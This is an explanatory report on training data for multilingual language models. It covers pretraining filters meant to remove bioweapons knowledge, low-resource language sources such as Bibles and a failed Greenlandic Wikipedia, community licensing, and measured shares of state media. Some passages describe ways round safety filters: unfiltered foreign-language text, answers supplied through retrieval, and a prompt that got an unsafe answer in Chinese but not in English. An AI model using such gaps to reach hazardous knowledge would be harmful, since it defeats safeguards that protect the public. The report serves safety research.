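In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract terms from 24,453 biology documents, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 entries, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. The strictest version of the filter discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. A less strict version, which the researchers used in the last phase of training,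 sent such documents to a classifier for a second check.

They tested the models on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Many of its questions can be guessed without that knowledge (the longest answer is correct 46% of the time), so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on unrelated tests didn't fall. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

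Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Performance on general knowledge, coding and prose did not fall significantly.

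Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test score can mislead. They had no labelled documents, so they compared classifiers on text that an AI system had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, scored best but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check behind a small fine-tuned classifier. Filtering with both slightly increased the model's score on dangerous questions, while filtering with the small classifier alone reduced it. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. Developers working in Hausa or Khmer could easily be misled in the same way, because synthetic or translated test text may be all they have.

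Other methods keep some of the harmful material but change how the model encounters it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined a safety classifier with safer rewrites of unsafe web pages, synthetic examples of refusals with moral explanations, and markers in the unsafe text that remained. The markers appear at random positions and make up 5% of a passage's length. Software can later steer the model away from text that would call for them. The share of attacks that succeeded on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks. Chen and colleagues object to training on marked text because the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, which someone might later extract.

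None of these results shows that the filters work outside English. O'Brien and colleagues give examples of blocked terms and test questions only in English. Chen and colleagues don't say which languages their training data contained, and the abstract of *Safety Pretraining* doesn't mention any. Commercial developers disclose even less. OpenAI said in the model card for an open model that it had filtered pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how much it removed or how it measured success.

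### When knowledge survives in another language

The design of the *Deep Ignorance* filter suggests that it could miss dangerous text in other languages. The first stage is a blocklist, and a document with fewer than two blocked terms goes straight into the corpus. A Russian or Chinese article on a dangerous subject would contain few of the English terms, apart from Latin species names and abbreviations, so it would often pass. Even an excellent multilingual classifier at the second stage wouldn't catch these articles, because they would never reach it.

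A relatively small amount of unfiltered text could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Suppose a corpus has a million English documents and 100,000 Chinese ones, and one document in a thousand is dangerous in both languages. If the filter catches 95% of the dangerous English documents and none of the Chinese ones, 50 English and 100 Chinese documents remain. Two thirds of the remaining dangerous documents would then be Chinese, even though the corpus started with ten times as many English documents.

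Whether those 100 documents would help someone who asks in English depends on how well knowledge transfers between languages. Some transfer seems likely, because in DatologyAI's experiments better English data raised scores on general knowledge and reading tests in other languages. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that behaviour transfers too, since safety training in one high-resource language also helped others. Russian and Chinese are therefore more worrying than Kamba as sources of harmful knowledge that a model could use in English, because they have more technical text and models understand them better. This inference is based on schoolbook questions and refusals, though, and weapons knowledge may transfer differently.

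A direct test would be to filter the English text, leave the Russian and Chinese text unfiltered, and question the resulting model in all three languages. The WMDP scores don't show where a filtered model's remaining knowledge came from. Anthropic's filtered model still scored 5.8 points above chance, but that knowledge could have come from English documents the filter missed, from other languages, or from ordinary science the filter was meant to keep.

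Models may learn false claims less reliably than useful facts, because other documents can contradict them. As a safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues added AI-written biology documents containing deliberate errors late in training. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone, and they suspect that the errors were too scattered to form a coherent false belief. A health rumour that hundreds of websites repeat in the same form may be easier to learn, especially in a language with few corrections. A model can also give safe answers in one language and unsafe ones in another. *All Languages Matter* describes a question that drew a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Chinese, which testing in English alone would have missed.

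Retrieval can still get around any pretraining filter. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### Missed documents and lost ones

A filter can miss harmful documents or remove harmless ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Recall is the share of harmful documents that a filter catches. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful documents. A filter with 95% recall, perhaps in English, leaves 50 of them in the corpus. A filter with 60% recall, perhaps in Swahili, leaves 400, or eight times as many.

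Suppose the Swahili filter also wrongly removes 1% of the 999,000 harmless documents, or 9,990. The developer could lower the score at which the filter rejects a document until recall reaches 95%. If this raised the rate of wrongful removals to 5%, the filter would catch 350 more harmful documents and discard 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 114 for each additional harmful document caught. That loss might be acceptable for English, but developers have much less text to spare in a language with only a few thousand documents.

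Recall is also hard to measure. With 60% recall, only about four in every 10,000 documents that passed the Swahili filter would be harmful, so a team could read thousands of documents and find one or two. Reading documents that scored just below the cut-off finds more harmful ones but misses any that the classifier confidently judged harmless. Chen and colleagues had people check samples of what their classifier had flagged, and the samples contained the intended material. Such a check can reveal wrongful removals but not the harmful documents that the filter missed.

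In O'Brien and colleagues' study, a blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents from the last phase of training, while a blocklist combined with a classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier thus approved nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. The researchers had almost 200,000 labelled documents to train that classifier. In a language without such examples, a developer may have only the blocklist and so also lose the documents a classifier would have kept.

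The losses are unlikely to fall evenly across communities. Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers flag words that marginalised groups have reclaimed and posts describing experiences of racism. They also warn that English-trained systems may mistake questions about Muslim religious practice for extremism. If errors like these occurred in filtering training data, they would remove what people wrote about their own lives but leave more formal accounts. A model trained on the remaining text would learn less about those communities and might be worse at recognising abuse directed at them. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found a related problem in finished models, some of which flagged too many politically sensitive topics in South Asian languages.

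Developers can reduce these losses by removing only parts of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this by trying to keep models from learning medicine. Filtering individual tokens slowed a 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of the subject by a factor of about 7,000, measured in computing power, and the effect grew with model size. Such a filter could delete a dangerous passage and keep the rest of a chemistry textbook. But it must judge text word by word, which is harder in languages where classifiers struggle even with whole documents. Rewriting unsafe pages, as Maini and colleagues did, preserves the subject but requires a model that writes the language well.

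For a small language, it may be better to have speakers review flagged documents than to delete them automatically. If a filter flags 5% of a 20,000-document corpus, a small paid team could read all 1,000 flagged documents. Their decisions would also provide labelled examples for training the next classifier.

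## Sources for languages with little good text

Penedo and colleagues found that Bible-related sites, Wikipedia and Wikipedia's sister projects supply more than half the documents in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script. Most of those documents come from the Bible-related sites.

The count relies on a hand-labelled list of about forty religious sites, so it misses Bibles published elsewhere. The list also includes the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, which publishes magazine articles on health and family life, so some of the text counted as Bible is modern prose.

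The large share of religious text partly reflects what is online and partly the tools that collect it, since language identification software trained mostly on religious texts is likely to recognise those texts best. Quality filters may add to the effect. For languages without a Wikipedia, several filters set their thresholds using the identification software's training text, so scripture may become the standard for normal writing.

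### What a model learns from a Bible

A complete English Bible has about 780,000 words. FineWeb2 has 570 million words of Swahili, roughly 700 times as many, even though Swahili is a low-resource language. Many languages have far less than a Bible's worth of other text, and 642 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations have no more than 100 documents.

A model can learn a language's spelling, common words and much of its grammar from a Bible translation alone, because the text is carefully edited. Developers can also pair each verse with the same verse in English, which makes the Bible useful for training translation systems.

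But the Bible has no words for vaccines, ballots or passwords. It consists largely of stories, laws, poems and letters, and little of it resembles a customer's complaint or a teenager's text message. A model can learn about vaccines from English documents, and some of that knowledge probably transfers, but it won't learn from them what Bemba speakers call a vaccine.

These gaps also affect safety. Threats and requests for illegal drugs often use slang and euphemisms that don't appear in scripture or encyclopedias. A model trained on little else in a language may fail to recognize and refuse such a request, or may refuse a harmless one because it contains an unfamiliar word.

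### Wikipedia

Wikipedia supplies modern vocabulary and facts. Its Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0) lets anyone reuse the text if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms, though how those conditions apply to a trained model is a question of copyright law. Many editions are small. Zulu has 27 million speakers, but in September 2026 its edition had 12,732 articles and 120 active registered users.

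A Wikipedia edition can be large without being a good source of training text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Swedish and Cebuano (a language of the Philippines) editions contain millions of pages made by automatic methods. Pages like these often repeat one template with different names and numbers, so a model learns little new after the first few hundred.

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) applied the kind of filters that developers normally use on web pages to every non-English edition of Wikipedia. The filters removed a large percentage of the text, including pages in the wrong language or script, repeated placeholder articles and many pages written by bots. In three language-modelling tests, models trained on the filtered text mostly matched or beat models trained on the unfiltered text. The gains were largest for the lower-quality editions. FineWeb2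 calculates some of its filter limits from each language's Wikipedia, so a low-quality edition can lead to poorly chosen limits.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compared how different Wikipedia editions cover the same concepts, and roughly measured how many articles come from bots and translation tools. It flagged an article if an editor had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, or if accounts with names ending in "bot" had created it or made up most of its recent editors. The test flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 13.3% of all 889 articles checked and 7% or less in most European editions.

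The test misses translations that people made elsewhere and pasted in, and it flags good translations along with bad ones. Excluding the flagged articles barely changed the study's measure of how differently the editions describe religious topics, so there was little sign that translation had made the editions more alike.

Translation can work well when fluent speakers check it. The Open Knowledge Association pays translators by the hour to turn machine drafts into Wikipedia articles. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post by the association's founder on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, reports an evaluation of 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the machine-written text before publication, and 5–6% of the errors had altered the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. The founder has an interest in the project's success,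 but the figures give little support for publishing machine drafts unchecked.

Translation tools have helped languages that have some text and enough editors. Kepa Sarasola, who began working on the Basque Wikipedia in 2011, credits better tools with making it possible to expand minority-language editions, according to Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026). Editors can choose which parts of an article to translate and which to write from scratch. Basque now has 712 million words in FineWeb2, more than Swahili, though Basque has perhaps a hundredth as many speakers.

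A much smaller community can also sustain a Wikipedia edition. Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, got an official Wikipedia in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator, where Wikimedia projects develop before approval. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the project was dormant for years until a group revived it by mobilising the community and training people.

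### How the Greenlandic Wikipedia failed

About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades, according to a Wikimedia committee member's comment reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. People who didn't speak the language supplied much of the missing content with machine translation. The results looked plausible to outsiders but contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities, according to an *MIT Technology Review* investigation recounted in Eurac Research's *Greenland*.

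*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) opens with Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany and moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic. When he began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, about four years before the article appeared, he started by deleting almost everything on it.

After the old articles were deleted, the edition's only active administrator had to keep removing new nonsense, at first from experimental Greenlandic translation software and later from tools such as Google Translate. In September 2025, the committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. Its reasons included the lack of a community, the risk of harm to the language and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator.

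Eurac Research describes how such articles can damage later AI systems. A translation system trained on little Greenlandic produces faulty text, and someone publishes it. A developer then trains a new model on crawled data that includes the page, and the new model makes similar mistakes. Wikipedia can be one of the largest bodies of Greenlandic text online, so faulty pages there matter much more than the same number would in English, where they would have little effect.

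A pipeline such as FineWeb2's might not catch these pages. Its labelling software identifies languages from patterns of letters, so an invented word with Greenlandic-looking syllables could pass as Greenlandic. The word-list test for mislabelled text might also miss them, because it exempts pages whose web address contains the language's code, as Wikipedia addresses do.

Closing the edition doesn't remove its articles from existing corpora either. FineWeb2 uses snapshots going back to 2013, so it may include pages that Wehr deleted years ago. A developer who wants to remove them has to find them in the corpus.

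Nobody has shown how much this loop has harmed Greenlandic models. Eurac Research explains the mechanism but doesn't measure it. A developer can weaken the loop by leaving out the bad articles or adding better text from elsewhere, but needs someone who can tell good Greenlandic text from bad.

### Books, official documents and broadcasts

FineWeb2 takes its text from ordinary web pages, so it leaves out PDFs and scanned books, which may contain much of what a small language has in print. To use a scan, a developer needs optical character recognition, software that converts an image of a page into text. If the software misreads one character in twenty and the errors are independent, it gets about 74% of six-letter words right (0.95⁶), but only 36% of twenty-letter words (0.95²⁰). Accuracy would therefore be poor for Greenlandic, which puts into one long word what English spreads over a phrase.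 In Yoruba, software built for English may drop the accents and dots that distinguish one word from another.

Copyright has expired on many old books, but their spelling may be out of date, and missionaries or colonial officials wrote many of them. Newer books are usually more useful for training, but developers need permission from publishers or authors.

Parliamentary debates, court rulings and schoolbooks contain edited modern prose, and some governments allow free reuse of them. If a government publishes in two languages, developers also get professional translations. Nunavut's legislature, for example, publishes its debates in both Inuktitut and English.

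A language with official status may still have little official text. Greenlandic is Greenland's official language, but Eurac Research reports that public authorities often write legal documents in Danish and translate them inconsistently. Danish is also the main teaching language in upper secondary schools, and the University of Greenland lacks teaching materials in Greenlandic. A developer who collected text from the government could end up with a corpus mostly in Danish.

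The official Greenlandic text that exists also favours Kalaallisut, the standard language, which comes from the west coast and is the only variety with institutional support. Speakers of Tunumiisut in the east and Inuktun in the far north can't easily understand it without learning it. A model trained on government documents would probably answer them in Kalaallisut.

The opposite problem arises when a corpus mixes varieties under one label. Seediq, spoken in Taiwan, has four dialect communities that share one language label. At a workshop there with Seediq speakers, organisers asked xAI's Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph of Chinese into Seediq. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) reports that speakers could understand the translation, but that it combined features of different dialects. The organisers couldn't tell whether the cause was their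 vague instruction or how the system looked up documents. In either case, better language labels would help only if they distinguished the dialects.

Broadcasters cover current topics that scripture does not, such as prices, diseases and elections, in language that a general audience understands. Their archives contain speech as well as articles. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of talk contain nine million words, more than ten times as many as a Bible. Turning the recordings into text requires speech recognition, which is weakest in languages with little data. The recordings and articles are usually under copyright. Some broadcasters take instructions from a government, so a developer needs to know whether a source is editorially independent, especially when it supplies a large part of a small corpus.

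### Paying for new text

A developer can also pay people to write or record what is missing, but this is too slow to fill a pretraining corpus. A person who writes 1,000 words a day would need 570,000 working days to match the Swahili text in FineWeb2.

Commissioned text makes more sense for post-training and testing, where a few thousand good examples can matter. Speakers can write the questions people actually ask, including rude or dangerous ones, and show how the model should answer. They can also record which dialect each example uses, which a web crawler can't. But a small group brings its own biases. If all the contributors are students in the capital, the model may learn to write like them.

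Governments sometimes help. In 2023, Iceland worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and Icelandic volunteers gave feedback on the model's answers. This work contributed mainly to post-training, and Icelandic already had an advantage in pretraining. FineWeb2 contains 1.7 billion words of it, three times as many as of Swahili, although Iceland has only about 400,000 people.

The arrangement would be harder to copy in a country with less money or with dozens of languages. A government may also have little interest in promoting a minority's language, and if it supplies an archive, it can decide what to leave out. Developers could also license good text from newspapers, publishers or national libraries so that a government isn't the only supplier, but they would still have to check what each collection covers.

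### Translated and synthetic text

Machine translation and models that write synthetic documents from scratch can both produce almost any amount of text in a language, on subjects that its speakers have never written about online. These methods are appealing for a language like Bemba, for which AfriqueLLM's developers had only 1.5 million tokens and used them five times over.

One weakness of translated text is that it keeps the subject matter of its source. When software translates an English article about mortgages into Hausa, the result still describes American or British mortgages. The translation may also follow English word order or use a rare formal word where a Hausa speaker would use a common one. Human writers make different mistakes, but one translation system can repeat the same mistake in a million documents, and a model trained on them may learn it as correct usage.

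Shen and colleagues used machine-translated safety examples, which helped less in low-resource languages than in others. Without a matching set written by speakers, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from translation. The Wikipedia filtering tests likewise don't isolate the effect of removing bot-written articles, because the filters also removed text in the wrong language and other junk.

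To isolate the effect of translation, a developer would need to train two otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text, one native and one translated, and test both on questions written by native speakers. Penedo and colleagues found that many non-English tests are themselves translations, and a model trained on translated text might do well on them because it has learned the same unnatural phrasing.

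Translated text is also difficult to keep out of a supposedly native corpus. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* describes an Italian editor with 57 articles that one detector flagged as AI-generated and another did not. The editor's notes showed they were translations from French. Translating an AI-written article can also spread its errors into languages where no detector works well.

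Setting aside some native text for testing is worthwhile even when there is too little for pretraining. Without it, a developer can't tell whether translated text has taught the model natural Hausa, for example, or Hausa that follows English phrasing.

The sources differ as much in their permissions and blind spots as in size:

| Source | Amount | Quality | Usual terms | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
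| Wikipedia | From a few articles to millions | Poor where few speakers edit | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Templates and unchecked translation |
| Religious texts | About 780,000 words in a full English Bible | Carefully edited | Older versions often free; many newer ones in copyright | Old-fashioned style and few modern subjects |
| Scanned books and PDFs | Potentially large | Depends on character recognition | Old books often free; newer ones need permission | Misread words and outdated spelling |
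| Parliamentary, court and school texts | Depends on the language officials use | Usually well edited | Varies by country; some free to reuse | Formal style, standard dialect and official views |
| Public broadcasters | Grows daily while funding lasts | Good modern prose; transcripts vary | Usually copyright | News subjects and, in some cases, state influence |
| Commissioned or community text and speech | Small | High if speakers check it | Contract or community licence | Contributors' own dialects and interests |
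| Translated and synthetic text | Almost unlimited | Weakest where native text is scarce | Depends on the source text and the tool | Foreign subjects, unnatural phrasing and repeated errors |
| Licensed archives and government partnerships | Varies | Often high | Contract | The partner's choice of material |

### Who gets to decide

Some communities don't want outside companies to collect their language at all, or want to set the conditions. Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that developers in Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, argue that Inuktitut language technology should remain community-owned, partly to protect against malicious uses of AI. Others object that companies take recordings and stories for free and then sell the product back to the people who supplied them. A community may also consider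 certain songs or ceremonies unsuitable for strangers, even if somebody has put them online.

An ordinary open licence doesn't address these objections, because it gives everyone the same permission. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence as an alternative. Under this licence, Te Hiku is the data's guardian rather than its owner, and anyone who wants to use the data needs permission, which is given for purposes that benefit Māori. For example, a school's pronunciation app might qualify, but a surveillance company's speech recogniser would not.

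Such a licence works best for material that the community still controls, such as recordings on its own servers. It offers less protection once copies are on the open web, where a crawler may collect them without the licence terms. If a developer has already trained a model on the material, withdrawing permission won't remove what the model learned.

The main argument against staying out is that speakers end up with worse models. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* gives an example of how a model can fail when it has very little data in a language. Bonaventure Dossou's mother and millions of others in Benin and neighbouring countries speak Fon, but a popular AI model described it as "a fictional language", and the article's author got the same result. People who depend on such a model for health advice or help with a government form may have to switch to French, and those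 who can't will not get that help.

But the Fon example doesn't show that companies should collect any text they can find. The Greenlandic Wikipedia was free to collect, and much of it was worse than useless. Speakers at Wikimania also warned that false information about Indigenous languages and cultures alienates potential contributors.

A licence that allows approved uses would partly address both sides' concerns, because a community could help improve a model while keeping control of its text. But these licences would be expensive to negotiate. A company might negotiate with one Māori broadcaster but is unlikely to do so for a thousand languages. Many communities also have no single body that can sign for everyone; Seediq speakers, for example, belong to four dialect communities. If negotiations fail, the company can leave the language out or use the Bible and whatever else it finds online.

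## How much state media the training data contains

When a language has little text online, one broadcaster or ministry can supply a large part of its corpus. Researchers have measured governments' share of the text with two methods. In the first, they count pages from the websites of state-affiliated outlets. In the second, they search the whole corpus for wording that a government wrote or selected, whoever published it. For Chinese, the first method gives 0.2% of pages and the second gives 1.64% of documents.

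### Counting pages by website

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* takes the website approach. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, relies on State Media Monitor's ratings of each outlet's funding, ownership and governance, and editorial autonomy. Dragomir (2022), in *A Typology*, combines these three factors into seven models. State-controlled outlets, at one end of the range, are fully subordinate to the authorities, according to State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025). Captured outlets, whose coverage the authorities shape less directly, form two models, one public and one private. The other four models are editorially independent, though three of them depend on the state for money, management or both.

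WorldStateMedia merges the seven models into two groups for most of its analysis. It counts state-controlled and captured outlets as "controlled" and the rest as "independent". Most of the world's state media falls into the controlled group. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025) puts 512 of 606 outlets there and gives only 19 the highest rating for independence.

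The researchers asked a language model for the web address of each outlet's newspapers, stations and agencies, then checked the answers by hand. They had 1,183 addresses and extracted every matching page from FineWeb (English, 2013 to mid-2025) and FineWeb2 (other languages, 2013 to mid-2024). After they dropped countries and languages with very few pages, 118 million articles from 136 countries and in 114 languages remained.

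These articles come from only 58 million distinct web addresses. Hugging Face removed duplicates within each English crawl but not across crawls, so an article that stayed online for years can appear many times. Counting each address once reduces the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, but the non-English part only from 39 million to 37 million. The larger total better reflects what a model is trained on, because the training data includes the repeats.

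A page from a state outlet isn't necessarily political. The paper's sample articles include an Azerbaijani agency's piece on honey and a Qatari newspaper's report on an FA Cup match. The counts cover all text from state outlets, so they overstate the amount of propaganda.

### Large shares of small languages

State-affiliated outlets supply well under 1% of English pages, but some smaller languages depend on them far more, as these figures from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* show:

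| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state-affiliated outlets (%) | Controlled outlets' part of that share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3 | 62.8 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3 | 83.3 |
| Swahili | 1.21 million | 4.7 | 7.5 |
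| Russian | 699 million | 1.0 | 94.0 |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2 | 74.8 |

State outlets account for only about 30,000 pages in Uyghur, compared with about seven million in Russian. They still make up a small part of the Russian text because there is so much from other sources.

A language can have a high share even when its speakers' own governments supply little of the text. State outlets in Kenya and Tanzania have only about 2,500 non-English pages in the dataset, but the Swahili total is about 57,000. Most of the Swahili text must come from other countries, probably from the Swahili services of foreign broadcasters such as Germany's Deutsche Welle. This explains why controlled outlets account for so little of it.

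The Uyghur figure, 17.8%, is harder to interpret. About 41% of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets with no rating, and the label "controlled" doesn't specify which government controls an outlet. WorldStateMedia applies it to Chinese state outlets and also to Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster known for its reporting on China's detention of Uyghurs. Without a breakdown by outlet, readers can't tell how much of the Uyghur corpus reflects Beijing's position.

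### Why controlled outlets now dominate in English

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. The first was in late 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, raising the controlled share from 36% to 60% between two crawls. The share then stayed mostly between 60% and 70% until the end of 2023. The second jump began after that, taking the share to about 80% by May 2024, and it kept rising.

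The recent jump came instead from a several-fold fall in independent pages, while controlled pages changed far less. The researchers attribute the fall to publishers blocking web crawlers. For example, if a crawl has 60 controlled pages for every 40 independent ones, and the 40 fall to between four and five, the controlled share rises from 60% to about 93% without any new controlled pages.

Controlled outlets' share of all English pages has barely grown. State media made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by controlled outlets' share of state media pages gives about 0.14% in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. The main change in English is that independent outlets have almost disappeared from new crawls, falling from about 0.22% of pages to 0.01%.

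The researchers inferred the role of blocking from page counts and didn't test it site by site. Archived copies of robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid, could show which broadcasters blocked Common Crawl and when. The explanation is plausible, though. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, point out that state-owned outlets often leave their articles free to read because they haven't faced the financial pressures that weakened newspapers in democracies. Publishers such as the *New York Times*, by contrast, are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment.

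Blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies it has already collected. A developer who trains on every crawl since 2013 still gets millions of older articles from independent broadcasters, but far fewer about recent events. Frontier developers may also run their own crawlers or license news, so the 93% figure for corpora built from Common Crawl may not apply to theirs.

### Today's labels on yesterday's articles

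WorldStateMedia applies State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to pages from every year. This matters most for the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) rated the agency independent from 2022 to 2024 and state-controlled from 2025. State Media Monitor based the change partly on a March 2025 executive order to dismantle the agency and on the appointment of politically aligned leaders, and it based the 2026 rating on reported interference in Voice of America's editorial decisions.

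A Voice of America article from 2015 therefore counts as controlled because of events ten years later. The United States has 15.7 million English pages in the dataset, more than any other country, and 58.3% of them count as controlled, though none would have under the 2024 ratings. The change in ratings reclassified about nine million pages as controlled, more than a tenth of the English articles.

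The controlled share also rises when the 2022 ratings are applied to every year, from 33% to 82%. Because these labels are fixed, the trend reflects changes in the number of pages and not changes in the ratings. But the choice of labels still matters, because a controlled share of 82% leaves a remainder more than twice as large as 93% does. A developer needs an outlet's current rating to choose sources today, but needs the rating from the year of publication to judge an old article.

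Even the list of outlets in State Media Monitor's database changes. According to its *United States of America (USA)* (2026), the American broadcaster PBS dropped out in 2025 and returned in 2026 as an independent public broadcaster.

### Two accounts of Crimea

The researchers compared the content of Russian-controlled and Ukrainian-controlled outlets. They used language models to extract factual statements from 269,001 articles and grouped the statements by topic. They instructed the models to discard opinions and predictions, so the remaining differences are in what each side presents as fact.

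The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The Russian outlets reported a referendum with almost 97% support, and the Ukrainian outlets described a vote under pressure from the Russian military. When Russia seized three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait in 2018, the Russian outlets reported that the vessels had crossed the border illegally. The Ukrainian outlets reported that Russian ships had fired on the vessels and captured 24 sailors.

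The researchers also had a language model answer 19 yes-or-no questions about English articles on Crimea, to find which answers best separated the two countries' reporting. One of the two most useful questions was whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia, a difference that a quality filter would miss.

The comparison included 215,984 English-language articles from Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most Crimea topics. The comparison leaves out private news organisations, which publish much of the English reporting on the war, so these figures don't show that English-language models are trained mainly on Russia's account.

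In the countries' own languages, the numbers were much closer, at 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones. That balance is probably due largely to how the researchers selected the articles. Across the whole dataset, Russia's outlets have 6.22 million non-English pages and Ukraine's have 335,000. The comparison also left out Ukraine's independent state-affiliated outlets, which account for about three quarters of the country's non-English pages.

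### Searching for the government's own words

Counting websites misses state text that appears elsewhere. Waight and colleagues used two collections of state-coordinated media to look for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. One contained 530,694 articles from commercial and party newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that an earlier study had traced to central government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Cleaning reduced the two collections to a total of about 622,000 articles.

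They then compared these articles with 189.5 million CulturaX documents by measuring how many runs of five words they shared. If no run repeats within a document, the similarity score is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the web page × runs in the article)

A web page with 400 runs that shares 120 of them with a 900-run article scores 120 / √(400 × 900) = 0.2, which is the threshold for a match. A page can match because of one long passage, even if the rest is advertising or other news. Two research assistants checked samples of the matches. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that in 85.6% of them, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 94.8%. Agreement was higher for closer matches.

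About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was much higher for political text, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, and was highest in documents that mentioned plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. When Waight and colleagues ran the same test with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of CulturaX documents matched, which makes Chinese state wording about twelve times as common in this corpus as Wikipedia's.

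The 1.64% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the two collections cover only part of what the state writes, and the match rate was higher when the researchers used articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of state television news. It could be too high because officials repeat set phrases, so a local government notice can match a news article without being copied from it. Such a notice still contains state wording, but the match isn't evidence that someone reprinted the news.

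The rate also varies with the source of the text, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a web page from the same project. The rate was 2.1% in mC4, one of the corpora that make up CulturaX.

### Why the two counts differ

Most matching documents come from sites that a list of state media would not include. Waight and colleagues checked the documents' web addresses and found that only 12.2% belonged to Chinese government domains or to any of 3,383 Chinese news sites. A developer who blocked all of these sites would remove 7.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX but keep almost 88% of the matching ones.

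The ten sites with the most matches include a party-owned news site, Xinhua and the central government's site, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together they supply about 21,400 matching documents, less than 1% of the total, because state wording has spread in small amounts across a huge number of sites.

Multiplying 12.2% by 1.64% gives 0.2%, the same as WorldStateMedia's figure for Chinese. This match is at most weak evidence that the two methods agree when both count only official sources, because CulturaX and FineWeb2 contain different documents and the lists of sites differ. Waight and colleagues included ministries and commercial news sites in China, while WorldStateMedia covers state-affiliated outlets that publish in Chinese, in any country.

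China's own outlets contribute much less than 0.2%. They have 419,000 non-English pages in WorldStateMedia, and even if all of these were in Chinese, they would make up less than 0.07% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2. Singapore's outlets have almost as many non-English pages. The count may miss Xinhua's Chinese articles, because a published excerpt from the list of sites gives only the address of Xinhua's English section, and the researchers may have matched the full address.

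The website count estimates how much text a developer would find using a list of state outlets. The wording count is closer to the amount of state-written text a model is trained on, but only for China, where researchers had the scripts.

### What deduplication leaves behind

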